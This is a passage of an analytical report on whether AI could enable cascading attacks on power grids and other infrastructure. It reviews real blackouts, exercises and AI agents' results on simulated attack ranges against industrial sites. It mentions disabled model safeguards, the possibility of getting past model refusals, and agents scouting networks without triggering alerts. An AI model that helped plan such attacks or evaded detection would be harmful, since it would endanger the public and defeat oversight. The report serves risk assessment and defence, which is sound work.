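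The measures damped the oscillations, but they also left less power flowing over more lines, and the lighter load on each line raised the voltage. ENTSO-E found that the voltage was still within the permitted range at that point. Power Magazine reports that it was below 420 kilovolts at 12:32, on a network designed for 400.

The operators also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because voltage had dipped during the oscillations. Spain's operators switched these reactors by hand, and when voltage climbed again they did not have time to reconnect them all. Only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32.

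Over the next 78 seconds, Spain lost more than 2,500 megawatts of generation. Some large renewable plants reduced their output first. These plants were set to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when the grid needed more absorption. Protective equipment then began to disconnect plants. Each disconnection shielded one plant from damage but further reduced absorption, which raised the voltage elsewhere and triggered more disconnections.

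Automatic load shedding started as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had built it for a shortage of generation, but this failure began with high voltage. Power Magazine reports that such schemes often disconnect solar panels along with the customers around them, so they can remove some of the supply they are meant to save.

One automatic response did help. Relays disconnected the lines to France, which kept the disturbance from spreading further into Europe but left the peninsula to fail alone. Engineers had accepted this tradeoff long before the event.

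### How much the measures contributed

The operators' measures against the oscillations are a clear example of a harmful side effect, but they were one factor among many. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination that also includes gaps in voltage control, differences in how countries regulate voltage, and rapid losses of generation. The panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Spain also let its grid run at higher voltages than the rest of Europe, which left little or no margin before plants disconnected. With more margin, the same measures would probably not have led to a blackout.

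The utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for a separate review by EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. The review judged the measures relatively ineffective even against the oscillations, which would make their side effect harder to justify. Both companies own power stations in Spain and had a stake in who was blamed. The panel, which included the Spanish and French operators and many outsiders, also had interests in the outcome, but its account better fits the recorded end of the oscillations. Both reviews found that Spain relied too heavily on equipment that people had to switch by hand.

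For the third premise, the most interesting detail is that the operators followed a protocol. Anyone who knew the protocol could have predicted roughly how they would respond to an oscillation, but the people who wrote and used it did not predict that this response would contribute to a blackout. Even afterwards, the panel could not establish why most of the last 928 megawatts to disconnect before the general collapse had done so.

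### Corrections in Spain

The panel recommended that generators adjust their reactive power to the actual voltage and that operators automate the switching of shunt reactors. It also recommended that Spain keep to the same voltage range as its neighbours and that all countries update their emergency plans to handle fast voltage rises. These recommendations are voluntary.

Spain has begun to act on the first. Since 17 March 2026, plants that pass a technical test have been able to follow voltage instructions from the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, in real time. By 30 October, plants totalling 15 gigawatts had qualified, out of 32.5 gigawatts that could take part (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). A qualified plant can provide the service when needed but may not be doing so at any given moment. In the meantime, Red Eléctrica has run more gas-fired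 plants to hold the voltage steady, and consumers pay for that. The regulator has found that the need for these plants is starting to fall.

Grid operators developed their procedures for countering oscillations over years of experience. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) urges them to check those procedures again for unintended consequences as the grid changes. A procedure that was harmless on a heavily loaded grid may cause harm on a sunny day when rooftop panels meet much of the local demand.

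### Colonial Pipeline's precautionary shutdown

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and other fuels from the US Gulf Coast to the north-east, found that criminals had broken into its IT. The group, DarkSide, used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut down its whole pipeline, about 5,500 miles long, to keep the attack from reaching the OT that ran it. It began restarting the pipeline on 12 May.

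The shutdown affected 45% of the East Coast's fuel supply, raised petrol prices and led to shortages at filling stations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned*. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told Congress a month later that the shutdown had been "absolutely the right decision" and that employees had done what they were trained to do, according to *Colonial Pipeline CEO Testifies Multiple Times Before Congress After Shutdown*.

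Investigators later found no sign that the intruders had reached the OT, so the company caused a large disruption to prevent something that may never have been about to happen. But its staff could not have known this on the morning of the attack, and intruders in control of a fuel pipeline could have done much worse than interrupt deliveries. The staff accepted the disruption, which was reasonable given what they knew, even if nobody in the control room had a good estimate of how large it would be.

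In 2022, the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA (the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration), alleged that Colonial's failure to plan adequately for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand had added to the national impact of the shutdown, according to World Pipelines' *PHMSA issues proposed civil penalty to Colonial Pipeline Co*. It proposed penalties of $986,400, of which $846,300 was for the lack of preparation. PHMSA had inspected Colonial's control rooms between January and November 2020 and told the company soon afterwards about this and other apparent violations.

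The regulator's proposed correction addressed what followed the shutdown, not the decision to shut down. Within 90 days of a final order, Colonial would have to test and verify its plan for running all its control rooms manually, according to MeriTalk. A company that can operate by hand can isolate its computers with much less disruption to everyone else.

*PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, by the industry law firm Vinson & Elkins, points out that the regulator never addressed whether Colonial should have kept the pipeline running despite the risk that intruders would seize control. It argues that the penalty gives companies an odd incentive not to shut down. That concern is reasonable, since a company that expects to be punished for the consequences of caution may be less cautious. But the alleged violation dated from before the attack,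 so a company could avoid this penalty by preparing properly and still shut down whenever it saw fit.

No public evidence suggests that DarkSide counted on the shutdown. Within days, the group announced that it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. A criminal gang's statement is weak evidence, but this one fits DarkSide's incentives. Ransomware gangs make their money by locking files, and a national fuel shortage brought the group far more police attention than it probably wanted. Colonial's response therefore caused most of the public damage, apparently without the attackers planning on it.

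### The 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid

The best public evidence of an attacker counting on the defenders' response comes from Ukraine. On 17 December 2016, a cyberattack cut power to part of Kyiv, and operators restored it by hand in about an hour. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

The outage was so short that early accounts tended to treat the attack as a test or a demonstration. In 2019, Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued that the blackout was only the first stage. In his view, the attackers expected the operators to restore power quickly and intended the restoration to cause physical damage. This part of the attack failed, apparently because the attackers made mistakes.

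If Slowik is right, the case fits the third premise in a way that Iberia and Colonial do not, because the attackers designed the attack with the defenders' response in mind. But analysts inferred that intention from the malware left behind, and none of the attackers has explained the plan. The dangerous part of the attack never worked, so nobody knows whether the operators would have behaved as expected or how much harm would have followed. The attack was also confined to one site, so even a success would not have shown that an attacker can use a response to spread a failure across a region.

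The attackers needed to predict little. Every grid company tries to restore power after a blackout, and an attacker can expect this without knowing who is on duty or what they will say on the telephone. An attacker who needed a particular response at each stage would have to predict far more.

After the attack, Dragos recommended that power companies have their engineers, operators and security staff rehearse such events together, including periods of running equipment by hand. The outage was brief largely because the Ukrainian operators could run their equipment by hand.

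A single inferred and partly failed case is very little evidence for a premise that the whole threat model depends on. Secrecy may hide other cases, because governments do not publish their attack plans and victims do not always publish what they find. But large blackouts lead to long investigations, and the official reports on the 2003, 2021 and 2025 blackouts describe accidents, weather and poor preparation.

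### How predictable defenders are

The most obvious objection to the premise is that operators have discretion, so a plan that depends on one decision fails if the person on duty makes a different one. An operator used that discretion to contain the second western US disturbance of July 1996. Colonial's staff had clear training, yet a year later lawyers could still argue about whether a pipeline company should shut down in such a case.

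Protective responses also vary with conditions that outsiders cannot easily see. The number of reactors connected in Spain at 12:32 depended on what operators had done during voltage dips a few minutes earlier. The effect of Italy's load shedding in 2003 depended on the time of day.

Many responses, however, are automatic. A relay acts before anyone can overrule it, and someone who knows its settings and the conditions on the grid can work out what it will do. This is the strongest argument for the third premise, and the fast stages of the 2003 and 2025 blackouts consisted mainly of automatic reactions. Human responses can also be nearly automatic when people follow a protocol, as the Spanish and French operators did.

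However, a device follows its actual settings, which may differ from the ones in the rulebook. T&D World reports that at least ten disconnections in Iberia did not comply with the requirements. Some plants had protection thresholds below the permitted limits, and some disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let the voltage spike pass. Rooftop solar panels also disconnected, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them. Anyone predicting the event from the published rules would have expected more plants to stay connected. Automatic responses are therefore predictable in principle, but mostly to someone with accurate data on thousands of devices, which even the operators lacked.

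Defenders also learn, so any plan based on their past behaviour should become outdated, but the record is mixed on how quickly. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica already knew that renewable plants were not helping to control voltage, and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules when the blackout happened. Colonial's regulator had warned it about manual operation before the attack. Officials in Texas had known of the loop between power cuts and gas supply since 2011. Defenders tend to learn faster after a disaster than after a warning, so a weakness they know about can stay open for years.

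Some corrections create new risks. People switched Spain's reactors too slowly, so the panel wants machines to do it, but machines are easier to predict than people, which could help an attacker. The same trade-off applies to automated containment of AI intrusions, which has to act faster than human staff can. Automation is clearly worthwhile for Spain, because slow switching contributed to an actual blackout and nobody has been shown to exploit an automatic reactor switch. Designers should still check what an automatic response does when it is triggered at the wrong time. The panel recommended regular joint drills for grid operators, local distributors and power producers, which could reveal harmful interactions between their responses before a real emergency does.

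## Published scenarios and exercises of combined attacks

The fifth premise is that a compound attack would cause widespread, lasting, catastrophic harm. The large blackouts of 2003, 2021 and 2025 were accidents or caused by weather, and the 2016 attack on Kyiv cut the power for an hour. Most of the evidence on this premise therefore comes from experts who have imagined a compound attack or rehearsed the response to one.

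Published scenarios follow an invented attack through to its consequences and sometimes estimate their financial cost. In exercises, utilities, city officials and soldiers respond to an invented attack. Both assume that the attack succeeds, because otherwise there would be nothing to study. A scenario can help to estimate the damage, and an exercise can show that two organisations don't know whom to call, but neither is evidence of how likely the attack is.

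### RAND's campaign against seven kinds of infrastructure

A 2024 RAND study describes a hypothetical campaign in which a foreign government disrupts American life to keep the United States out of a war abroad, and several thousand Americans die. RAND wrote the study for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Nine researchers reviewed published material and interviewed experts inside and outside RAND. They condensed the government's 16 official infrastructure sectors into seven: communications, financial services, health care, municipal services, energy, transport and water.

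That death toll is part of the fictional scenario, and RAND offers no calculation behind it. It is far higher than the toll of any blackout described so far, including the highest estimates for Texas. RAND's main argument is that adversaries have already tried each type of attack in the scenario against American systems. But several of those precedents were intrusions that broke nothing. Even a full set of precedents would not show that the attacks could work together, and the researchers acknowledge that the United States has never faced anything like the whole campaign.

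The findings about the response are more convincing because they depend less on the details of the scenario. Fighting a war and handling a domestic emergency would require the same people. State governors would want the National Guard at home, but the Army and Air Force keep much of their medical capability in it. Some reserve cyber specialists also have security jobs at private companies. RAND concludes that the country is unprepared and has no process for coordinating so many organisations in such a crisis. It recommends that governments and infrastructure companies plan, train and share information beforehand, and that officials try out new procedures in small emergencies, when mistakes do less harm.

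RAND also expects the public's reaction to cause part of the damage. It cites the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack, saying that the attack caused no direct fuel shortage and that panic buying emptied the filling stations. This probably understates the effect of the shutdown itself, but the buying plainly made things worse. An attacker could expect this reaction without knowing much about any particular operator.

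Two of the researchers, Tom Wingfield and Bridget Kane, presented the work to a military audience in February 2025. According to NSI's *Defending the United States Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (2025), they said that nobody can eliminate the risk but that preparation can greatly reduce the impact. Kane cited the COVID-19 pandemic, which strained many sectors at once, as an example of sectors failing together. The pandemic was largely a common-cause failure, so it is weak evidence that trouble in one sector would spread to the rest.

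### What a long blackout might cost

Lloyd's *Business Blackout* (2015) considers how many claims insurers would face after a cyberattack on the US grid. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies wrote the scenario with advice from insurers, security companies, NERC and American and British government officials. The researchers published only superficial details of the attack, for security reasons, and stressed that it was not a prediction. To test the insurance industry's assumptions, they avoided an event in which the US government would step in to cover insurers' losses.

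The scenario assumes that the attack causes lasting physical damage to equipment and leaves 93 million people in 15 states without power. Deaths rise as health and safety systems fail. Ports close, and water supplies are disrupted because the pumps have no electricity. The researchers estimate that this would cost the US economy $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers would pay $21.4 billion in the milder case, about 9% of the economic cost, and $71.1 billion in the extreme one. Claimants would include companies far outside the blackout whose suppliers had stopped delivering, and households whose frozen food had spoiled.

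These costs are far higher than those of the 2003 blackout, which affected 50 million people and cost the United States at most $10 billion. The lower figure from Lloyd's comes to about $2,600 per person who loses power, compared with a few hundred dollars at most in 2003. Much of the gap comes from the longer outage in the scenario, and some from counting damage that spreads through the economy afterwards.

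The 2021 Texas outages make the numbers look less extravagant. They cost one state between $80 billion and $130 billion, a third to a half of the lower figure for fifteen states. Some of that came from burst pipes and other cold damage, part of which would have happened even with the power on. Still, a few days without electricity in severe cold did damage approaching the scale that the researchers had imagined for a much larger and longer blackout. The fifth premise therefore doesn't need an attack as large as the one they imagined, though the attacker would need good timing or good luck.

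### What rehearsals find

NERC's Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) has held an exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. In the eighth, in November 2025, utilities responded to a simulated coordinated attack by a foreign state, according to SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*. The American Public Power Association (2025) reported that more than 370 organisations took part over two days, 48% more than in 2023, and that a discussion exercise followed on the third day.

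Small and medium-sized utilities accounted for much of the growth. *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025) reports that their participation rose by 70%. Graham, head of security at a power cooperative, also describes a scaled-down version that lets utilities without the staff for the full exercise choose only the events that suit their systems. Taking part can also help a utility meet NERC's mandatory standards, one of which requires companies to test their incident response plans at least every 15 months. Some of the growth may therefore reflect these standards more than greater worry about attacks.

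The lessons have mostly concerned communication and coordination. One recommendation after the 2021 exercise was closer coordination between the electricity and gas industries, both day to day and in emergencies, according to NERC's *Operational Communication, Collaboration and Coordination Key to Industry Success during an Event*. The exercise confirmed a problem already known from the Texas outages nine months earlier. Daily Energy Insider reported that the 2023 exercise led to recommendations on keeping voice and data links working and on running energy markets through a long disruption.

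NERC released the lessons from the 2025 exercise on 2 March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. Participants found that government agencies gave them varying guidance on drones, including on which detection equipment they could legally use. NERC asked the US and Canadian governments to clarify the guidance and say what help companies could expect during an attack, Utility Dive reported. A power-flow simulation would not have revealed this problem, which can delay the response to a real emergency by hours.

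The US Army's Jack Voltaic exercises start with a city, rather than with the power industry as GridEx does, on the reasoning that people would feel the worst effects of an attack locally. Cyber Florida, a partner in a more recent exercise in Tampa, explains that the Army also has its own interest, because its bases rely on the same infrastructure as the communities around them.

The Army Cyber Institute at West Point held the first Jack Voltaic exercise in New York. Two of the officers involved later told the R Street Institute, a think tank, that each sector had its own channels for reporting an incident but that there was "not a lot of crosstalk" between sectors. This matters because such channels would miss a failure that crosses from one sector to another. A real example came later, in the Texas outages, when utilities cut power to gas facilities that nobody had registered with them as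 critical.

Houston hosted the second exercise in 2018, with 200 participants from 44 organisations, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The organisers wanted to develop a way for a city to rehearse its response to a combined physical and cyber attack, and to examine the military's ability to protect networks. Their objectives also included showing off Houston as an emerging leader in responding to cyber incidents, according to the Army Cyber Institute's *Jack Voltaic 2.0*. That aim makes the exercise a poor way to find out how badly a city would cope.

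*Cyber Response is a Team Effort* (Beum, 2020) announced that the third Jack Voltaic exercise would run online for Charleston and Savannah in September 2020. *Jack Voltaic 3.0 Cyber Research Report Executive Summary* (Fletcher, Mitchell et al., 2021) presents it as a step toward a framework that any city could reuse. According to the project's *Final Progress Report*, the institute and its partner, Norwich University Applied Research Institutes, also ran two related exercises in the same cities under the name Jack Pandemus. AFCEA's *What Does the Future Hold for Jack Voltaic Cyber Exercise?* reports that the work influenced the Army's operations manual, but that the money from Congress later ran out and the institute had to look for partners to continue it.

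The *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) describes a U.S. Naval War College game in which private companies had a similar view of who responds first. The companies looked to federal agencies for information about threats, but once the game involved physical damage or deaths, they relied on local emergency managers and state resources such as the National Guard. They mainly wanted the military to stop attacks before a major campaign began and to deter them by threatening retaliation. This makes RAND's worry about the National Guard look more serious, since the companies were counting on a force that the Pentagon might need elsewhere.

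Exercises probably make the response look better than it would be in a real attack, because participants know they are in an exercise, have set aside time for it and have brought the right colleagues. Exercises also reveal little about how long a confused control room takes to understand what is happening. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators went an hour and a half without knowing that they had an emergency.

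### Estimates of how likely such an attack is

The Cambridge researchers describe their scenario as improbable but place it within the 1-in-200-year benchmark, the rarity of disaster that insurers must be able to survive. Taken literally, this means a chance of at least 0.5% a year, or about 5% over a decade. The figure is a judgement about plausibility, not a calculation from past losses, because no cyberattack had caused losses on that scale when the researchers wrote. The scenario also limits what the attackers can do, and Lloyd's tells insurers not to treat the threat as unlimited.

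A 2024 forum post used that scenario to examine how much AI would help the attackers. Its writer guessed that the chance of an attack on this scale was between 0.1% and 1% a year, and stressed that it would be difficult, since even states struggle with much smaller attacks. The writer also thought it very plausible that operators could use reserves and undamaged plants to restore supply within a day, even if some generators were damaged. The post took its consequences from the same scenario as the insurers' benchmark, so the similarity between them is not independent confirmation.

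The post was based on two weeks of research, and its writer called the conclusions tentative and asked experts to correct them. The writer judged that the AI of the time gave attackers useful help, but not enough to change the odds much, partly because equipment makers and grid companies keep detailed data private. The writer also warned that the estimate could rise quickly. AI systems have since become far better at hacking, so the judgement about AI is out of date, although the point about data may still hold.

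Riedman makes a broader objection in *The Cold War on Terrorism*, arguing that terrorist groups lack the intelligence, organisation, people and money for a campaign that exploits the links between infrastructures, and that such a campaign does not match their past targets. Capable AI could make up for some of what these groups lack, as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear. It would do little to change their choice of targets, because a group that prefers other kinds of violence has no use for a better plan to attack the grid. Riedman's objection also leaves out hostile states, which are the attackers in RAND's study and in GridEx.

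### How long large outages last

Much of the harm in these scenarios depends on how long the power stays off. Many backup generators are designed to run for a limited time, after which hospitals, water systems and telephone networks are in much more trouble. The table compares the outage lengths assumed in the scenarios with those of actual blackouts.

| Event | Scenario or real | Time without power |
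|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Scenario | About two days in one power cut, three days in another |
| Lloyd's, 2015, milder version | Scenario | Half of supply back in three days, other areas out for up to two weeks |
| North America, 2003 | Real | Up to four days, then rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario |
| Italy, 2003 | Real | Half of demand back in six and a half hours, 99% in 15 |
| Texas, 2021 | Real | Up to four days |
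| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Real | Up to about 16 hours |

The durations in RAND's scenario are ordinary by this standard. The scenario becomes catastrophic because of how many services fail together and how the public reacts, which are the parts with the least evidence. The insurers' scenario does not depend on the public's reaction, but even its milder version leaves some areas without power several times longer than any real blackout in the table.

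The real blackouts were fairly short because cascades mostly disconnect equipment without destroying it, as in 2003. Outages of weeks or months generally follow widespread physical destruction, as in Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria wrecked the grid in 2017 and the last customers waited most of a year for power. An attacker who wanted a long outage would therefore have to destroy a great deal of equipment without relying on the cascade to do it. This makes the first and fifth premises less closely linked than the threat model suggests, because the disconnections that spread a failure across a region also tend to preserve the equipment needed for recovery.

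A deliberate attack could still slow restoration in ways that accidents don't, because operators might hesitate to reconnect equipment they no longer trusted and would have to search for intruders while they rebuilt the grid. Real blackouts are therefore an imperfect and probably optimistic guide to such an attack. The exercises don't settle the question either, because GridEx lasts two days and the worst of a long outage comes later.

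The margin for recovery may also be shrinking for reasons unrelated to attacks. In the *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), NERC's chief executive told Congress in March 2026 that North America faced more frequent and more serious long disruptions, possibly including "national consequence events". He attributed this mainly to demand for electricity growing faster than supply. Operators with little spare generation would probably take longer to recover from an attack or a storm.

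## How AI systems perform in simulated attacks on industrial sites

Scenarios and exercises assume that the attack succeeds. Government institutes, AI companies and security firms have begun to test part of that assumption by letting AI models attack simulated networks and industrial equipment. Their results are evidence about the fourth premise, that AI can plan and carry out such operations better than current attackers can.

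The best models can now complete a simulated attack on a small industrial site without human help. But the tests gave them advantages that a real attacker might lack, and each test covered only one site.

Many of these tests use a cyber range, a closed, simulated network for trying out attacks and defences. The model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and choosing its next step by itself. Testers give it a goal and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. A larger budget lets it keep trying for longer.

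### AISI's two ranges

The most informative record comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested successive models on the same two cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, and Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute counts the steps each model completes, so a model that doesn't finish an attack still gets a score.

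The institute's March 2026 paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the corporate range, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required more money but no technical skill from the operator. The best single run completed 22 steps, work that would take an expert about six hours.

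Models did much worse on the industrial range. The newest models were the first to complete any of its seven steps reliably, and they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. No run completed more than three.

A month later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to solve the corporate range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, as many as the best single run in the March paper. It could not finish the industrial range, but it got stuck in the IT sections, so AISI cautioned that the result does not show it is bad at attacking OT. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed at the IT steps, not at the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

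The low industrial scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these models understood industrial equipment. Counting completed steps can mislead when the steps must be done in order, because a model that gets stuck on a hard early step never attempts the later ones, even if it could do them.

In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the industrial range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anthropic had not released a new model in between, and AISI notes that its estimates can change noticeably with a later version of the same model.

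| Model | Corporate range (32 steps) | Industrial range (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Best models in the March paper | 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens | 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, 3 at most |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Did not finish |
| GPT-5.5, by May | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Did not finish |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |

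The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which proves that it can succeed but gives only a rough idea of how often it would. The result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Comparisons with human experts are also rough. The March paper estimated that the whole corporate attack would take 14 hours of expert work, while the April post estimated 20.

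### How quickly the results go out of date

AISI also has a set of shorter, self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It uses these estimates to work out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends. They succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, so AISI can no longer measure them well with this set. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has found a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months for software engineering tasks.

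AISI lists several reasons for caution. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and most of the completion times are estimates. The tasks also cover only some of the skills a real attack requires. Even so, the direction of the result was the same whichever models AISI left out of the calculation.

The International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without human involvement. The scores in the March paper were consistent with this, but the judgement was already doubtful by May, and by December it was wrong for at least one demanding simulated network.

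That network is Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI has built. Despite its name, it simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, not a power station (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security design. Unlike many ranges, it contained no route that the designers had planted for the attacker to find.

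OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every run that they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both formed hypotheses about the network and ran experiments to test them, an approach that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, according to Zorz.

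Zero Energy has no industrial equipment, so it does not show that these models could operate a plant. It still matters for industrial sites because Cooling Tower's IT sections stopped the models that failed there in the spring, and the December models did well at breaking through IT.

### Booz Allen's laboratory

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm, tested AI models on industrial systems in an isolated laboratory and published the results in October 2026. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models met all eight of the firm's attack goals and moved a robot arm within minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that one attack went from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The models did not know the systems beforehand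 and changed their approach when blocked.

This is the most direct evidence that AI models can reach physical equipment, but it is hard to interpret. The models passed the test completely, so it doesn't show where their limits are, and eight harder goals might have produced a very different score. Moving a robot arm in a laboratory is also very different from damaging a public service, because an operating plant has staff who can intervene and, often, separate safety systems that shut equipment down.

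Booz Allen sells AI cybersecurity tools, as CyberScoop notes, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. Its argument that most defensive work still relies on slow processes built around people is also a reason to buy those tools. That interest doesn't make the results wrong, and AISI, which sells nothing, reported a result in May on the industrial range that broadly agrees with them. AISI's agents finished in only three of ten attempts, while Booz Allen's met every objective, but the difference is probably due more to the difficulty of the two tests and the months between them than to either tester's motives.

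### Frenos's test of planning

The study closest to what the threat model describes comes from Frenos, a company that sells cybersecurity for industrial systems. It tested whether AI models could plan an attack, without having them carry it out. Researchers gave ten models information about potential targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach a particular objective (reported in Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan.

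Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The others did far worse, including three that Frenos considered frontier models, which succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best non-American one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

The wide spread in scores is hard to interpret because Frenos did not name the models. If the weaker frontier models lacked the skill, planning ability is still confined to a few systems. If they often refused to help, their scores measure their safeguards more than their ability, and someone who got around the safeguards would see better results. The open-weight result is worrying in either case, because the best foreign model outperformed three frontier models and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

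The test has two weaknesses as evidence about real attacks. A plan can satisfy the researchers who grade it and still fail at an actual plant. The models received the information they needed about the target, which a real attacker would have to collect. Missing data is also a main obstacle to predicting how a failure will spread, and this test removed a version of that obstacle.

Harry Thomas, a founder of Frenos, thinks the study may understate what the models can do because its researchers used a fairly simple setup to guide them. He also argues that AI removes a limit on human attackers, who get tired and run out of time while studying an unfamiliar industrial network. This seems right, and endurance may matter more than cleverness, since mapping an industrial site is slow and tedious.

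Sabin also mentions that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack could disrupt a service. This lowers the skill needed to cause some harm, but it makes the harm less predictable, which is a problem for an attacker whose plan depends on a particular system failing in a particular way.

### A simulated water plant

In the oldest of these experiments, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude to re-create attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Defenders do this to find out which attacks they would miss, then repeat it after making changes to see whether the changes worked. The laboratory runs the simulation for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

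Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that Claude cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours. When one of the tools the researchers had supplied failed, Claude found another known method and continued.

The experiment took place in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, which is far behind current models. It also depended heavily on people, who had built software that turned plain-language instructions into actions on the network and had chosen the type of attack to re-create. AISI's tests suggest how much this help mattered. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, would succeed 80% of the time only at hacking tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes, under a tight budget and with simple software around it. The two tests measured different things, so their results are not directly comparable.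 But with good tools and expert direction, a modest model did work that it almost certainly could not have done alone.

The water plant is therefore better evidence for the threat of people using AI than for the threat of an AI acting without direction. A skilled team would work faster with a model like this. Someone without the skill to build the tools would have gained much less in 2025, though the December results suggest that this gap is closing.

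### Defenders and alarms

AISI's two original ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The agents also started with access to the network, so the tests did not cover breaking in. Zero Energy was more realistic because its computers had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to what that protection detected.

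The lack of penalties matters a great deal for a model that fails often. An agent that succeeds three times in ten has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries, but only a 30% chance if it gets a single try. In a range, failed tries cost only money. At a real plant, an early failure might alert the staff, who could change passwords, disconnect the network or call the police before the attacker tries again.

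*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measured how active defence affects attackers' success by adding AI agents that monitor the network, strengthen its defences and respond to intrusions during the attack. Depending on the scenario, attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of attempts without these defenders and in 0% to 55% with them. The paper argues that better models will help both sides equally, so the balance between them will hold as AI improves.

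That may be true of a cyber range where both sides run the latest model, but it is less convincing for a water company. Attackers can adopt a new model the day it comes out. Many operators of critical services, though, are short of staff and money, and testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt the service, as Sabin notes.

Agents also seem to leave signs that could alert defenders. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests published in June with the involvement of the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found such signs when AI systems faced active defences. It also found the systems far from reliable as attackers, because their results varied greatly between runs and they struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in. The December results superseded the finding about reliability, at least for one network, but they did not test the finding about warning signs, because nobody was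 monitoring Zero Energy for them. That finding may not hold for long either. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that agents can already study a network without necessarily triggering alerts.

A detected attack has not always failed. After Colonial Pipeline found its intruders, the company's own shutdown caused most of the harm to the public. In a compound attack that relied on defenders' reactions, an agent that set off alarms might still help the attacker. Cyber ranges that score an agent only on whether it reaches its goal cannot measure this effect.

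The other simplifications could make the range easier or harder to attack than a real site. Zero Energy was small, with no real users, cloud services or old equipment. Zorz also reports that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, that AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons, and that the systems lacked the latest security updates. But old equipment and missing updates are common in industry, and a range without defenders could be a fair model of a small utility with no security team on duty at night. AISI also thinks that a larger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it could improve the results.

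AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the Zero Energy tests. This was appropriate for measuring what the models can do, but an ordinary customer making the same requests would face refusals and monitoring.

### From one site to a cascade

None of these tests required a model to plan across several infrastructures, or to forecast how a failure in one system would spread to another or how operators would respond. Those abilities distinguish the threat model from the ordinary fear that AI will make hacking easier. The tests strongly support the claim that AI can help people attack a single poorly defended site, but they don't test whether it can plan failures that cascade across infrastructures. Governments might keep the results of such a test secret, so the lack of published results is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

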